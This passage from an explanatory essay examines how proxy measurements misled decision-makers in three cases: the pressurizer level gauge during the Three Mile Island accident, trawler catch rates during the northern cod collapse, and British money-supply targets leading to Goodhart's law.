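In normal operation, liquid water completely fills everything outside the pressurizer, so the only free water surface is in the tank. If the system loses water, that surface falls. Let W be the volume of liquid water in the whole system, V the volume of everything outside the pressurizer, and S the volume of steam outside the pressurizer. The liquid outside the tank is then V − S, and the liquid inside it is

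W − (V − S) = W + S − V.

Because V is fixed, the gauge tracks W + S, which is as good as measuring W only when there is no steam elsewhere (S = 0). Given the tank's diameter, each inch on the gauge represents about 24 gallons. If the system loses 1,000 gallons while the rest of it is full of liquid, the level falls by about 42 inches. If 1,500 gallons of steam form elsewhere at the same time, the level instead rises by about 21 inches.

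How the water level responds to a leak also depends on where the leak is. If a pipe breaks low in the system, steam in the pressurizer pushes the tank's water out towards the break, and the level and the pressure fall together. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was on top of the pressurizer, so steam escaped and the pressure fell, but water from the rest of the system flowed up into the tank.

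As the pressure fell, the hottest water outside the pressurizer began to boil, first at the top of the reactor vessel about two minutes into the accident, then in the main pipes by about five minutes. The steam pushed still more water into the pressurizer. Operators normally kept the level there between 200 and 260 inches. Anderson (1986) reconstructed the readings in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*.

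| Time since the pumps stopped | Level in inches | State of the cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 224 | Liquid everywhere outside the pressurizer |
| 8 seconds | 256 | Heating up and expanding |
| 54 seconds | 158 | Contracting after the reactor shut down |
| 6 minutes | Over 400, off the scale | Boiling outside the pressurizer |
| 10 to 73 minutes | 360 to 390 | Increasingly mixed with steam |
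| 139 minutes | About 310 | Below the top of the core |

In the last row the gauge was still well above its normal range, although the core had begun to emerge from the water.

Several investigators found this so implausible that they suspected the gauge. They proposed that hydrogen had bubbled out of its measuring lines, that the water in the lines had boiled, that the lines had burst, or that heat had damaged the sensors. Anderson examined and rejected each idea. Three independent sensors agreed closely 43 minutes into the accident and again after about seven hours. He concluded that the gauge had shown the pressurizer's water level correctly, to within about 4 percent of its range.

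The pressurizer did contain water, but that water was needed in the reactor. The pipe between the pressurizer and the reactor's cooling loop dips below both of its ends, like the bend under a sink, and this helped trap water in the pressurizer after the loop had begun to empty. Anderson cites computer calculations in which draining the pressurizer into the reactor would have kept the core covered for up to an hour longer.

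### What the operators did

Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level in the pressurizer kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Frederick later told the President's Commission that he thought the injection was excessive and that "we were soon going to have a solid system". A system is solid when water fills it completely, including the pressurizer, leaving no cushion of steam. Its pressure is then hard to control and may damage the equipment. The operators had been trained to prevent this, and the gauge indicated that it was about to happen.

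They then began draining water from the system as well. In the first section's terms, they were steering by a level that had stopped responding to the goal. Draining lowered the pressure further and let more steam form, which kept the level high and gave them a reason to keep draining. This was close to an extremal failure, except that a stuck valve, rather than optimisation pressure, first took the plant out of the conditions in which the level was informative.

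Soon after 5 a.m. the four pumps that circulated water through the reactor began to shake, because they were now pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the shaking would break something, so they turned the pumps off. At 6:22 they shut a backup valve called the block valve, which stopped the leak. It is still unclear who suggested this. Frederick once testified that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to try.

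Even then, the operators waited almost another hour to restart the high-pressure injection, and ran it for only 18 minutes. They resumed at 8:26, and the water probably didn't cover the core again until about 10:30. By then, parts of the fuel had reached perhaps 4,000 °F. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the commission expected the release to have a negligible effect on physical health. It also found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open, if nobody had throttled the injection.

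### Finding the hidden water

In control theory, a system is observable if someone who knows how it works and what its inputs were can determine its hidden state from the available measurements over time. At Three Mile Island, the hidden state included the volume of water, W, and the volume of steam outside the pressurizer, S. The pressurizer level depends only on W + S, so the gauge can give the same reading for a full reactor and a half-empty one. A more accurate gauge would not have helped.

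Pressure and temperature add information because they determine whether water boils. Water boils at 605 °F when the pressure is about 1,600 psi, but at 545 °F when it is about 1,000 psi. Cooling water at 570 °F is therefore 35 degrees below boiling at the higher pressure. If the pressure drops to 1,000 psi, the same water is 25 degrees above boiling, and some of it turns to steam.

The control room displayed both the pressure and the temperature, but nothing on the panel showed that the combination meant boiling. An operator had to look up the boiling point at that pressure and compare it with the temperature while more than 100 alarms were going off. After about the first five minutes, this check would have shown him that the water was at its boiling point and that S might no longer be zero, so he would have known not to trust the level as a measure of the amount of water.

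The operator still could not have worked out from pressure and temperature how much water was left. In boiling water each determines the other, so reading both instruments gives no more information than reading one. By 30 minutes into the accident the pressure had settled near 1,000 psi, and it stayed there for the next 43 minutes while the reactor continued to lose water. But even without knowing the amount, knowing that the water was boiling and that the pressure had fallen when he had done nothing to lower it was enough reason to leave the injection on.

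Other instruments were more informative than the water-level gauge. Twenty minutes into the accident, the neutron detectors began to read high because steam was displacing the water around the core. Water was also filling the basement of the containment building, and Frederick had the pumping stopped because he didn't know where the water was coming from. Both signs were hard to explain without a leak.

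Even with years to study the data, investigators could not fully reconstruct the reactor's state. Nobody had recorded how much water the operators injected after they took manual control, so Anderson relied on estimates. He also used the pressurizer level to infer conditions elsewhere, since the level was informative again when interpreted with a model that included steam in the reactor.

### Davis-Besse and the unanswered warnings

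Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the emergency injection. The reactor escaped serious harm because the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power, so the fuel gave off much less heat, and because the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

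On 1 November a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly wrote a memo pointing out that operators at Davis-Besse had stopped injecting water without regard to the pressure. He suggested guidelines and asked colleagues for their thoughts. A colleague named Walters replied, defending the operators on the grounds that they had followed their training. Walters also assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the event, discusses the memo and the reply in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

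Other warnings were clearer. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company in the strongest terms to give operators new instructions. He wrote that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had warned that such a mistake was likely. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had analysed the same combination of rising level and falling pressure, and both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC received his analysis. According to the President's Commission, neither notified the companies that ran the reactors.

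The people reading the gauge therefore lacked existing knowledge that they needed to interpret it correctly. George Kunder, an engineer who reached the control room at 4:45 a.m., had never seen a high water level together with low pressure. He testified that the two "have always performed consistently".

### Operator error, training or instruments

Other investigations attributed the accident to operator error. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the injection on, but said this did not explain why they turned it down. It blamed their training, confusing procedures, the lost warnings and the design of the control room.

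Derivan thinks this was still too hard on the operators. He argues that the root cause was training by a manufacturer that didn't understand leaks from the top of the pressurizer. The manufacturer's rule for controlling injection worked for breaks in the pipes, and a trainee who didn't follow it would fail the certification exam. Devanney's blog post on the accident, *A Little Background*, adds that the training simulator always moved the pressure and the level together, and stopped if a trainee let the system go solid.

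Derivan suspects that the investigators understood all this and left it out, partly to stay clear of a coming lawsuit. He admits that this is speculation, and the commission did report that the NRC and the suppliers also lacked understanding. He also has a stake in the answer, since his own crew made the same mistake. But his best evidence is that individual carelessness is a poor explanation for why all five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse agreed with cutting the injection, and why a different crew at another plant did the same 18 months later.

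Training doesn't explain as well why the leak lasted over two hours. The Davis-Besse crew had been taught the same rule and still found their open valve in about 20 minutes, so the diagnosis was possible. The Three Mile Island crew can be faulted for missing it, given the hot drain pipe and the flooded basement. But the light gave them reason not to suspect the valve, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer ran more than an hour and a half late. Kunder and other senior staff who arrived during the morning also struggled to understand what was happening.

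The rule about injection and the light over the valve were separate faults, and correcting either one would probably have saved the core. A better rule would have led the operators to keep the reactor full despite the leak. If the light had shown the valve's real position, they could have closed the block valve within minutes.

### More direct instruments

After the accident, regulators required control rooms to display the actual position of relief and safety valves, a rule described in the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. The Electric Power Research Institute evaluated acoustic sensors that attach to the valve or a nearby pipe and pick up the noise of steam rushing through. These sensors are also proxies, but they detect the flow itself rather than the command to close the valve.

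The NRC asked plants to combine several instruments to give an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret indication" of inadequate reactor cooling by January 1982. A saturation monitor compares the temperature of the cooling water with its boiling point at the current pressure, a comparison nobody made in 1979. Thermometers at the top of the core, readable up to at least 1,800 °F, show whether the fuel is overheating the steam around it. The NRC also told plant owners to evaluate gauges for the water level in the reactor itself. A separate gauge had to show how much water had collected in the containment building, up to 600,000 gallons at newer plants.

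The NRC also required these readings to remain informative from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. They had to detect poor cooling both when pumps were driving a mixture of steam and water through the core and when still water was boiling away, without false alarms from unrelated causes. No single instrument does this easily. For example, many level gauges measure a difference in pressure, which also changes when the pumps are moving the water. The NRC therefore recommended backing up a level gauge with a different kind of instrument, such as the thermometers above the core.

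## How catch rates hid the decline of northern cod

Fisheries scientists can't see how many fish remain in the sea, so they use proxies to estimate the number. Governments use these estimates to decide how many tonnes boats may catch. For northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, one of the proxies was the amount of cod that trawlers caught per hour. This figure rose from 1988 to 1990 while the stock was shrinking.

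Northern cod had supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. In the early 1990s the stock fell by more than 90 percent, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024), and in 1992 the government closed most of the fishery.

### From past catches to a quota

A stock assessment starts with past catches. Scientists estimate how many cod of each age the fleet landed each year. For each year class (all the fish born in the same year), they add up the catches over its lifetime and allow for fish that died of other causes. The total is the number that must have been alive when the year class was young. They call this method sequential population analysis.

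The method works well once a year class is almost gone, but a quota depends on the fish still in the sea. Suppose boats caught 10 million fish from one year class last year. If that was a tenth of the fish, 90 million are left, but if it was a third, only 20 million are. Scientists can't tell which is right from the catch alone, so they calibrate the analysis with an index, a measurement they assume is proportional to the stock. They choose the answer that makes the calculated stock follow the index most closely.

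The government bases the quota on the estimated size of the stock. If it wants boats to take 20 percent of the stock and the estimate is twice the true figure, boats that fill their quota will take 40 percent of the actual stock.

Scientists had two main indices of northern cod abundance. One was the catch rate, or catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. The other was a research survey, in which a government vessel tows a standard net at randomly chosen positions in each part of the stock's range.

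If there are twice as many fish, a net should catch twice as many in an hour, which makes the catch rate an appealing measure of abundance. Boats already record their catches and hours, and they make far more tows than a research vessel can. Observers on Canadian trawlers recorded 29,864 tows between 1980 and 1989, and the logbooks covered more. The catch-rate series for northern cod also went back to 1962, long before random surveys began.

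Large trawlers catch more than small ones, and fishing is better in some places and seasons than in others. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) describes how the department's scientists used a statistical model to correct catch rates for these differences from 1980 onwards. The model could not correct for skippers getting better at finding fish, or for fish becoming easier to find.

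### When a catch rate falls too slowly

A simple model of the catch rate is

catch rate = q × N^β,

where N is the abundance of fish and q is the catchability, which measures how easily a unit of effort catches them. The catch rate is proportional to abundance only if β = 1 and q stays constant.

If β is less than 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. For example, if β = 0.3 and the stock falls to 20 percent of its original size, the catch rate falls only to 0.2^0.3, or about 62 percent of its original level. Someone who assumes that the catch rate is proportional to the stock will then estimate about three times as many fish as there are, and a quota meant to take 20 percent of the stock will take about 62 percent.

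Knowing the true β would help, but the catch rate would still be a poor measure of the stock because its gain, in the sense used for the chemical plant, is too small. To recover N, an analyst would have to raise the catch rate to the power 1/0.3, so a catch rate 10 percent too high would give a stock estimate 37 percent too high.

A change in q can also hide a decline, even when β = 1. If better equipment doubles a boat's catching power while the stock halves, the catch rate stays the same. The two problems can be hard to tell apart, because q × N^β equals (q × N^(β−1)) × N. In the example with β = 0.3, an analyst who assumed β = 1 would conclude that q had tripled.

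In *Catchability in Some of the Major Groundfish Fisheries* (1988), Pinhorn described three ways catchability can rise as a stock shrinks. When cod are scarce, a larger share of them may stay near the bottom, within reach of the net. They may also gather in a smaller area, with the densest groups thinning out more slowly than the stock as a whole. Finally, the boats may concentrate on a smaller area.

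Imagine a sea divided into 100 squares. Ten squares hold 50 tonnes of cod each and the other 90 hold 5 tonnes each, for a total of 950 tonnes. If the 90 poorer squares lose nine-tenths of their fish, the total falls to 545 tonnes. Catch rates will stay the same for boats that fish only in the ten best squares, but a research survey that samples squares at random will show that the average per square has dropped by about 43 percent.

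### What happened off Newfoundland

Catch rates were already a poor guide to the size of the northern cod stock in the 1970s. Pinhorn compared the catch rate with a sequential population analysis's estimate of the total weight of fish large enough for the boats to catch. The last column is the catch rate divided by that weight, with 1962 set to 1.

| Year | Catchable stock (thousand tonnes) | Catch-rate index | Catchability |
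|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,917 | 2.53 | 1.0 |
| 1973 | 865 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 1975 | 348 | 1.42 | 3.1 |
| 1976 | 202 | 1.16 | 4.4 |
| 1980 | 726 | 1.30 | 1.4 |

Between 1973 and 1975 the stock fell by 60 percent while the catch rate rose by 16 percent. From 1976 to 1980 the stock more than tripled, but the catch rate rose by only 12 percent.

Pinhorn attributed the change mainly to the boats. Across nine stocks of cod, haddock and flatfish, average catchability rose and fell with the vessels' average engine power, but he found no reliable correlation between catchability and fish abundance. Trawlers of more than 1,800 tons did a growing share of the fishing until 1975. That share then fell rapidly, especially after Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977 and many large European trawlers left. The correlation with engine power is strong, but it rests on only eight years of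 vessel data. Northern cod were also scarcest when the big trawlers were most active, so the two causes are hard to separate for this stock. Whatever the cause, Pinhorn warned that such trends in catchability could bias the stock estimates used to set quotas.

Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted survey tows by the weight of cod in the net. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows with less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 percent, while the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. The share with more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992, then dropped to zero.

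Hutchings explained this with a model in which cod form a small, constant number of dense groups, each surrounded by areas where cod are sparser. As boats remove cod from a dense group, others move in from the surrounding area. The sparser areas therefore empty first, and a trawler that can find the dense groups keeps catching about as much per hour until the stock is nearly gone.

Murphy and Shelton report that in the last years before the closure, trawlers kept their catch rates high by fishing dense groups of cod in a small part of the fishing grounds. The catch-rate index dropped steeply only after 1990.

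Catch rates can hide a decline even when skippers report them honestly. Skippers fish where they expect to catch the most, so their logbooks record conditions in the best places they could find. Once the cod had gathered in a few of those places, the conditions under which catch rates tracked the size of the stock no longer held, much as in extremal failure.

### Whether catch rates caused the overestimates

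In 1994 Hutchings and a colleague, Myers, argued that reliance on commercial catch rates was one of two main reasons boats overfished the stock between 1977 and 1991. They calculated that the catch rate varied with roughly the 0.4 to 0.5 power of stock size, so if the stock fell to 20 percent of its earlier size, the catch rate would fall only to about half. In 1996 the fisheries scientists Walters and Maguire also blamed catch rates for the overestimates of the stock.

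Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the department that had made the assessments, thought this analysis was superficial. Hutchings and Myers had used catch rates from one size class of trawler, without the usual corrections, and compared them with the total stock. The assessments of the early 1990s had used corrected catch rates and compared them with the number of fish at each age.

Murphy and Shelton therefore repeated the test, comparing the index from the 1991 assessment with later stock estimates calibrated with research surveys alone. A straight line fitted the data well until about 1988, and a power curve gave a slightly different fit only for cod aged five and six. In 1989 and 1990 the catch rates were above the line. Murphy and Shelton took this as a sign that catchability had changed, either because the boats had become more effective or because the cod had become more concentrated.

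They also reviewed the assessments year by year and found several mistakes. From 1982 to 1984, scientists combined catch rates from the fleets that fished before 1977 with those from the mainly Canadian fleet that followed. The two fleets caught different shares of the stock for the same effort, so the combined series made the stock look larger than it was. In 1985 the scientists dropped the older data and sharply cut their estimate of the stock's size.

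The next large overestimate came from the research survey. In 1986 the survey index jumped, while the catch rate hardly changed. The survey result inflated the 1987 assessment, and scientists revised their estimate of the stock downwards over the next two years. A random survey can easily produce such a jump when most of the fish are in a few places. If 1.5 percent of tows land on a dense group, only about three tows in a survey of 200 will do so, and a few lucky tows can change the result considerably.

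By 1988, the calibration gave the survey about seven times as much weight as the catch rate. The catch rate still contributed to overestimates just before the closure. But Murphy and Shelton attributed most of the error in 1991 and 1992 to the fish born in 1986 and 1987, which had looked plentiful in the survey when young and then disappeared at age five or six.

In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) re-examined the question by testing alternative relations between catch rate and stock size and by re-estimating the historical stock from research-vessel data alone. He compared the result with estimates based on both surveys and commercial catch rates. If the catch rates had caused most of the overestimate, leaving them out should have removed most of it. He found that they had contributed to overestimating the stock in some years, but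 no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

Shelton's result is good evidence against blaming the collapse on one wrong exponent, but it is less informative about whether catch rates could be trusted. If cod gather as their numbers fall, catchability rises, and the effect on the catch rate is the same as having β below 1. Two unusual years are not enough to distinguish a β below 1 from a proportional relationship whose catchability changes, and either would have misled an official setting a quota in 1990 equally. Shelton has the stronger case on the size of the error, because the survey accounted for much of it.

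The argument was also about the department. Hutchings and Myers had suggested that its scientists' overestimates probably reflected the rapid growth that managers had predicted. Murphy and Shelton read this as an accusation of dishonesty and rejected it. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* gives the background to such suspicions. A politically independent board had once overseen most of the research, but the government dissolved it in 1979. Shelton's conclusion defends his own employer, but anyone with the survey data can repeat his comparison.

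### Where the fish went

Shelton's comparison uses the survey as its standard, so it can't detect an error that the survey shares. If the cod also became easier for research vessels to catch, the survey would have hidden the decline too.

Winters and Brattey (1998), in *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, examined this possibility and two others. The first explanation is that boats had been overfishing the stock since the mid-1980s and the surveys didn't detect it. The second is that causes other than fishing suddenly killed the cod in the early 1990s, and the surveys were accurate. The third is that the cod began to spend the winter close to shore, which the offshore survey didn't cover.

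A statistical model by Myers and Cadigan supported the first explanation. It put the stock in 1991 about 75 percent below its 1985 level, while the official 1991 assessment showed it as roughly stable. For the model to be right, the survey's catchability would have had to triple between 1987 and 1991. Because the survey used standard gear and strict procedures, that would require a large change in the behaviour of the cod. Myers and Cadigan suggested that the fish had become more concentrated.

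Winters and Brattey used catches from cod traps set along the shore as an independent check. Good trap sites are limited and people use the same ones every year, so Winters and Brattey argued that changes in effort should not much distort the relationship between the total trap catch and the abundance of young cod. The trap catches were consistent with the official assessment but not with Myers and Cadigan's model. Winters, who had criticised the department's use of catch rates in 1986, now rejected the first explanation.

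The trap catches are weaker evidence than he and Brattey suggest. In one comparison, they took the stock estimates for 1986 to 1991 from an analysis that other scientists had calibrated with trap catches, so some agreement was to be expected. They also assumed that fishing effort was steady, but Murphy and Shelton calculated that trap effort in Trinity Bay had increased at least fourfold between 1987 and 1990. Traps also catch mostly young fish. Gillnets, which catch older cod, showed declining catch rates along part of the coast from the late 1980s.

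In the department's present model, much of the collapse is due to natural mortality, meaning deaths from causes other than fishing. The estimated natural mortality rate for cod aged five and over rises from below 0.4 a year to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. If nobody fished, about 67 percent of the fish would survive a year at a rate of 0.4, but only 8 percent would at 2.5. Starvation is a plausible cause, because the stock of capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991.

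However, the model attributes every missing fish to some cause, so cod that boats caught but didn't report could be counted as natural deaths. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says it can't rule this out from its results. Hutchings concluded in 1996 that excessive fishing was the only significant cause of the decline.

Researchers also disagree about whether the cod moved south. Hutchings argued that the stock had declined without shifting south. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, found that cod did move south in the early 1990s, and that the shift did not just appear to happen because boats emptied the northern grounds first. If they are right, some of the dense groups that kept catch rates high may have formed because fish arrived from elsewhere.

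### The assessment today

Commercial catch rates no longer enter the assessment. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) lists the data its model uses instead, which include the research trawl survey, an inshore survey, counts of juvenile cod, past acoustic measurements, tagging, and the size and age composition of the landings. Since a 2023 review, the model has covered the years from 1954 onward instead of from 1983, and it uses capelin abundance to help predict natural mortality.

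A research survey provides information that commercial crews have no reason to collect. It samples places where cod are scarce, which are the first to show a decline, and its fine-meshed net catches fish too young for the fishery. The net and procedure stay the same, so a better engine or fish finder doesn't raise the survey's catch.

But the survey only helps if it takes place and covers the fish. There was none in 2021 or 2022, and the 2025 survey had gaps. Some cod may now spend the winter inshore or farther north, outside the survey area. Tagging could provide a check, but fishers have not returned more tags even though they have caught more cod, so the fishing rate estimated from tags is lower than the rate estimated from catches and surveys. For now, the department has left out all tagging data since 2020, which made the model's estimates more stable, but nobody knows why the tags conflict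 with the other data.

The review also changed the limit reference point, the size below which the department considers the stock to be suffering serious harm. The limit went from the average weight of spawning cod in the 1980s to 40 percent of the weight that would support the largest sustainable catch. The old and new models gave similar estimates of spawning cod for 2021, 411,000 and 368,000 tonnes, but the old model's estimate was 0.52 times the old limit and the new model's was 1.16 times the new limit. The change in the limit therefore took the stock out of the Critical Zone, the lowest of three categories.

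The government lifted the moratorium in 2024, after Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) placed the stock about 20 percent above the new limit. By 2026 the estimate was 542,000 tonnes, 2.3 times the limit, which put the stock in the Healthy Zone. These ratios imply that the limit was about 790,000 tonnes before the review, 317,000 after it, and 238,000 in 2026. Under the old limit, the 2026 stock would still be in the Critical Zone. The department warns that falling reference points have improved the stock's apparent status more than the increase in cod justifies.

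In June 2026 Fisheries and Oceans Canada announced that the northern cod quota would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Boats caught 810,000 tonnes in 1968, the fishery's peak. The fish harvesters' union, FFAW-Unifor (2026), had already welcomed the stock assessment and said its members had reported strong signs of rebuilding for years. The members may well be right, since the survey has also found more cod and other bottom-living fish, but catches were also good in 1990, while the stock was declining.

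The conservation group Oceana Canada disagreed with the new label, claiming in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* that it doesn't reflect a meaningful increase in the amount of cod. This goes too far, because the department's estimate of the spawning stock rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2026. The group's objection to the quota is stronger. In *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), it calculates that foreign fleets and recreational fishing will bring total removals to more than 65,000 tonnes. For removals of about 64,000 tonnes a year, the department itself projects a 44 percent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 percent chance that it will be back in the Critical Zone.

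## What central banks steer by when the economy cannot be observed directly

A central bank changes interest rates today to affect inflation a year or two from now. Statisticians publish output and price figures weeks or months late and then revise them, so the bank learns only slowly whether it chose well. In the meantime, it has to rely on quantities it can observe sooner.

Economists classify these quantities by how the bank uses them. An instrument is something the bank can set more or less exactly, such as the interest rate it charges other banks. The final goal is usually low, steady inflation, often together with high employment. An intermediate target is something the bank can't set directly but tries to keep on a chosen path, because it expects that doing so will achieve the final goal. In the 1970s several central banks used the money supply, the total of cash and bank deposits,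 as an intermediate target. An indicator is a quantity the bank monitors but doesn't try to control, such as share prices.

The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain without pushing inflation up. If output is above the sustainable level, the bank should expect inflation to rise. But nobody can measure the sustainable level, even years later, so the gap is always an estimate.

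Britain chose the money supply as its intermediate target, and American policymakers in the 1970s relied on the output gap. Both had trouble.

### Money or the interest rate

A central bank can fix the interest rate or the money supply, but not both. If it fixes the money supply, the interest rate moves until people are willing to hold that amount of money, whereas fixing the rate means supplying as much money as people want at that rate. William Poole worked out which of the two the bank should hold steady in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model* (1970), much as Skogestad later did for valves and flows.

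Poole's model has two equations:

Y = a₀ + a₁r + u

M = b₀ + b₁Y + b₂r + v

Y is national income, r is the interest rate and M is the amount of money. Higher interest rates discourage spending, so a₁ is negative. People need more money when incomes are higher, so b₁ is positive, and they hold less of it when other assets pay more interest, so b₂ is negative. The last terms, u and v, are shocks to spending and to money demand. For example, firms might suddenly want to build factories (u), or people might suddenly want to keep more money in the bank (v).

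Suppose a₁ and b₂ are both −1 and b₁ is 1. If the bank holds the interest rate at the value that is best on average, income differs from its desired level by u. If it holds the money supply instead, income differs by (u − v)/2.

A spending shock of 4 therefore raises income by 4 under a fixed interest rate, but only by 2 under a fixed money supply. The extra spending makes people want more money, and because the supply is fixed, the interest rate rises and discourages enough spending to halve the increase in income. The fixed interest rate does better with a money-demand shock of 4, because the bank supplies the extra money and income doesn't change. Under a fixed money supply, the interest rate would rise with no extra spending to offset, and income would fall by 2.

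Poole measures the loss by the average squared miss. The table assumes that the two shocks are independent and that spending shocks have a variance of 1.

| Variance of money-demand shocks | Loss, interest rate held | Loss, money held | Loss, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the bank lets the money supply respond to the interest rate. When the rate rises, the bank can't tell whether spending or money demand caused it, so it acts on the more likely cause. If the variance of money-demand shocks is 3, it should add two units of money for each one-point rise in the rate. If that variance is below 1, it should remove money. To find the right response, the bank must know the size of both kinds of shock and the slopes of both equations. Poole warned that a combination chosen by intuition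 could do worse than holding either the money supply or the interest rate fixed.

If the bank could see income at once and its actions worked at once, it could correct any departure from its income target directly. But Poole assumed that income figures arrive one period late, while figures for money and interest rates arrive continuously. The economist Martin Bailey had earlier suggested identifying the shock by checking whether income and the interest rate moved together, but the bank doesn't have the income figure when it has to act.

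Poole thought a fixed money supply was probably a better starting point than a fixed interest rate. But Ray Fair later compared the two in a large model of the American economy, in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Macroeconometric Model*, and found them about equally good at stabilising output. Holding money steady made share prices and some components of output much more volatile. A central bank that holds money steady also relies on the demand for money being stable.

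### The British money equation

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when it had no resident expert in monetary theory. As he recalls in his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), the International Monetary Fund was then lending to Britain on condition that credit stayed below a ceiling. The Fund calculated the ceiling by forecasting national income and working out how much money people would want at that income. This method made sense only if the demand for money was predictable, so the Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether it was.

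Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, published their results in 1970 in the Bank of England's *The importance of money*. They had to decide what to count as money, because no clear line separates it from other assets. People can spend the money in a current account at once, and they can use a savings deposit almost as easily. M1, or narrow money, covers cash and the deposits people can spend immediately. M3, or broad money, adds deposits that pay interest, and £M3 is the part of M3 held in sterling. Goodhart and Crockett found a fairly stable relation for both broad and narrow money. The Bank preferred the broad measure, mainly because it could trace that measure's growth to government borrowing, bank lending and other sources.

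Graham Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), re-estimated the relation with data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. His equation for M3 was

ln M = constant + 0.16 ln Y + 0.36 ln P − 0.51 ln(1 + r) + 0.64 ln M₋₁

where Y is real income, P is the price level, r is the interest rate on competing assets and M₋₁ is the money people held in the previous quarter. Each quarter, people make up about 36 percent of the difference between the money they have and the money they want. A 10 percent rise in prices eventually makes them want about 10 percent more money, because Hacche built that assumption into the equation. A 10 percent rise in real income makes them want about 4.5 percent more.

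A government could put its desired path for incomes and prices into such an equation and calculate the matching growth of money. If money then grew faster, the government could conclude that spending was too high. But this reasoning depends on the income coefficient, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### How deregulation changed broad money

Until 1971 the British authorities limited bank lending directly, and the large banks agreed among themselves to pay depositors 2 percentage points less than the Bank of England's lending rate. The Bank of England wanted to remove the limits, which it considered inefficient and increasingly easy to avoid. Goodhart's results helped its case, because if the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the amount of money with interest rates alone. The reform took effect in September 1971.

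The equation for M3 failed almost immediately. Hacche found that M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the next ten quarters, and eight of those errors were too large to be chance. The M1 equation had only two significant errors over the same period. The equation for companies' deposits was out by more than 11 percent in one quarter. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 percent, M3 by 75 percent and companies' holdings of M3 by 100 percent.

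Hacche's explanation was that banks had begun to compete for large deposits by offering market interest rates. The big banks also issued certificates of deposit, which are large deposits that the holder can sell, in their own names for the first time. A company that would once have put spare cash into local-authority bonds now left it in a bank, where it counted as part of M3, a measure of broad money. M3 had mostly consisted of spending money and ordinary savings. It now also included a good deal of professional investment, so its growth was a weaker sign of future spending.

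At times the distortion was extreme. Banks were slow to change the rates at which they lent to their best customers, while the rates on large deposits followed the market. A company that borrowed £1 million at 10 percent and deposited it in a bank at 10.5 percent, for example, would earn £5,000 a year, and M3 would rise by £1 million although nobody had bought anything.

Hacche tested his explanation by adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation. The fit improved, but the coefficients on income and on other interest rates also changed, so the new rate did not account for everything. It also couldn't explain why households' deposits began to grow faster than their own equation predicted in 1973, more than a year after the reform. Still, Canada had seen similar growth in its banks' deposits after removing similar restrictions in 1967.

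### What Goodhart wrote in 1975

Goodhart presented *Problems of Monetary Management* at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The paper described operating Britain's revised system of monetary control as troublesome and at times unhappy. It also contained what people now call Goodhart's law, that a statistical relation tends to break down once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes".

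*Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's short first-person account, describes his original remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Central banks in several countries had picked the measure of money that had, until then, had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many such relations had broken down, which wasn't surprising after an oil shock and a property crash. Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the central banks had chosen. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* cites later support from Andersen, who compared several developed economies in 1985 and found that in each the targeted measure behaved differently from the others.

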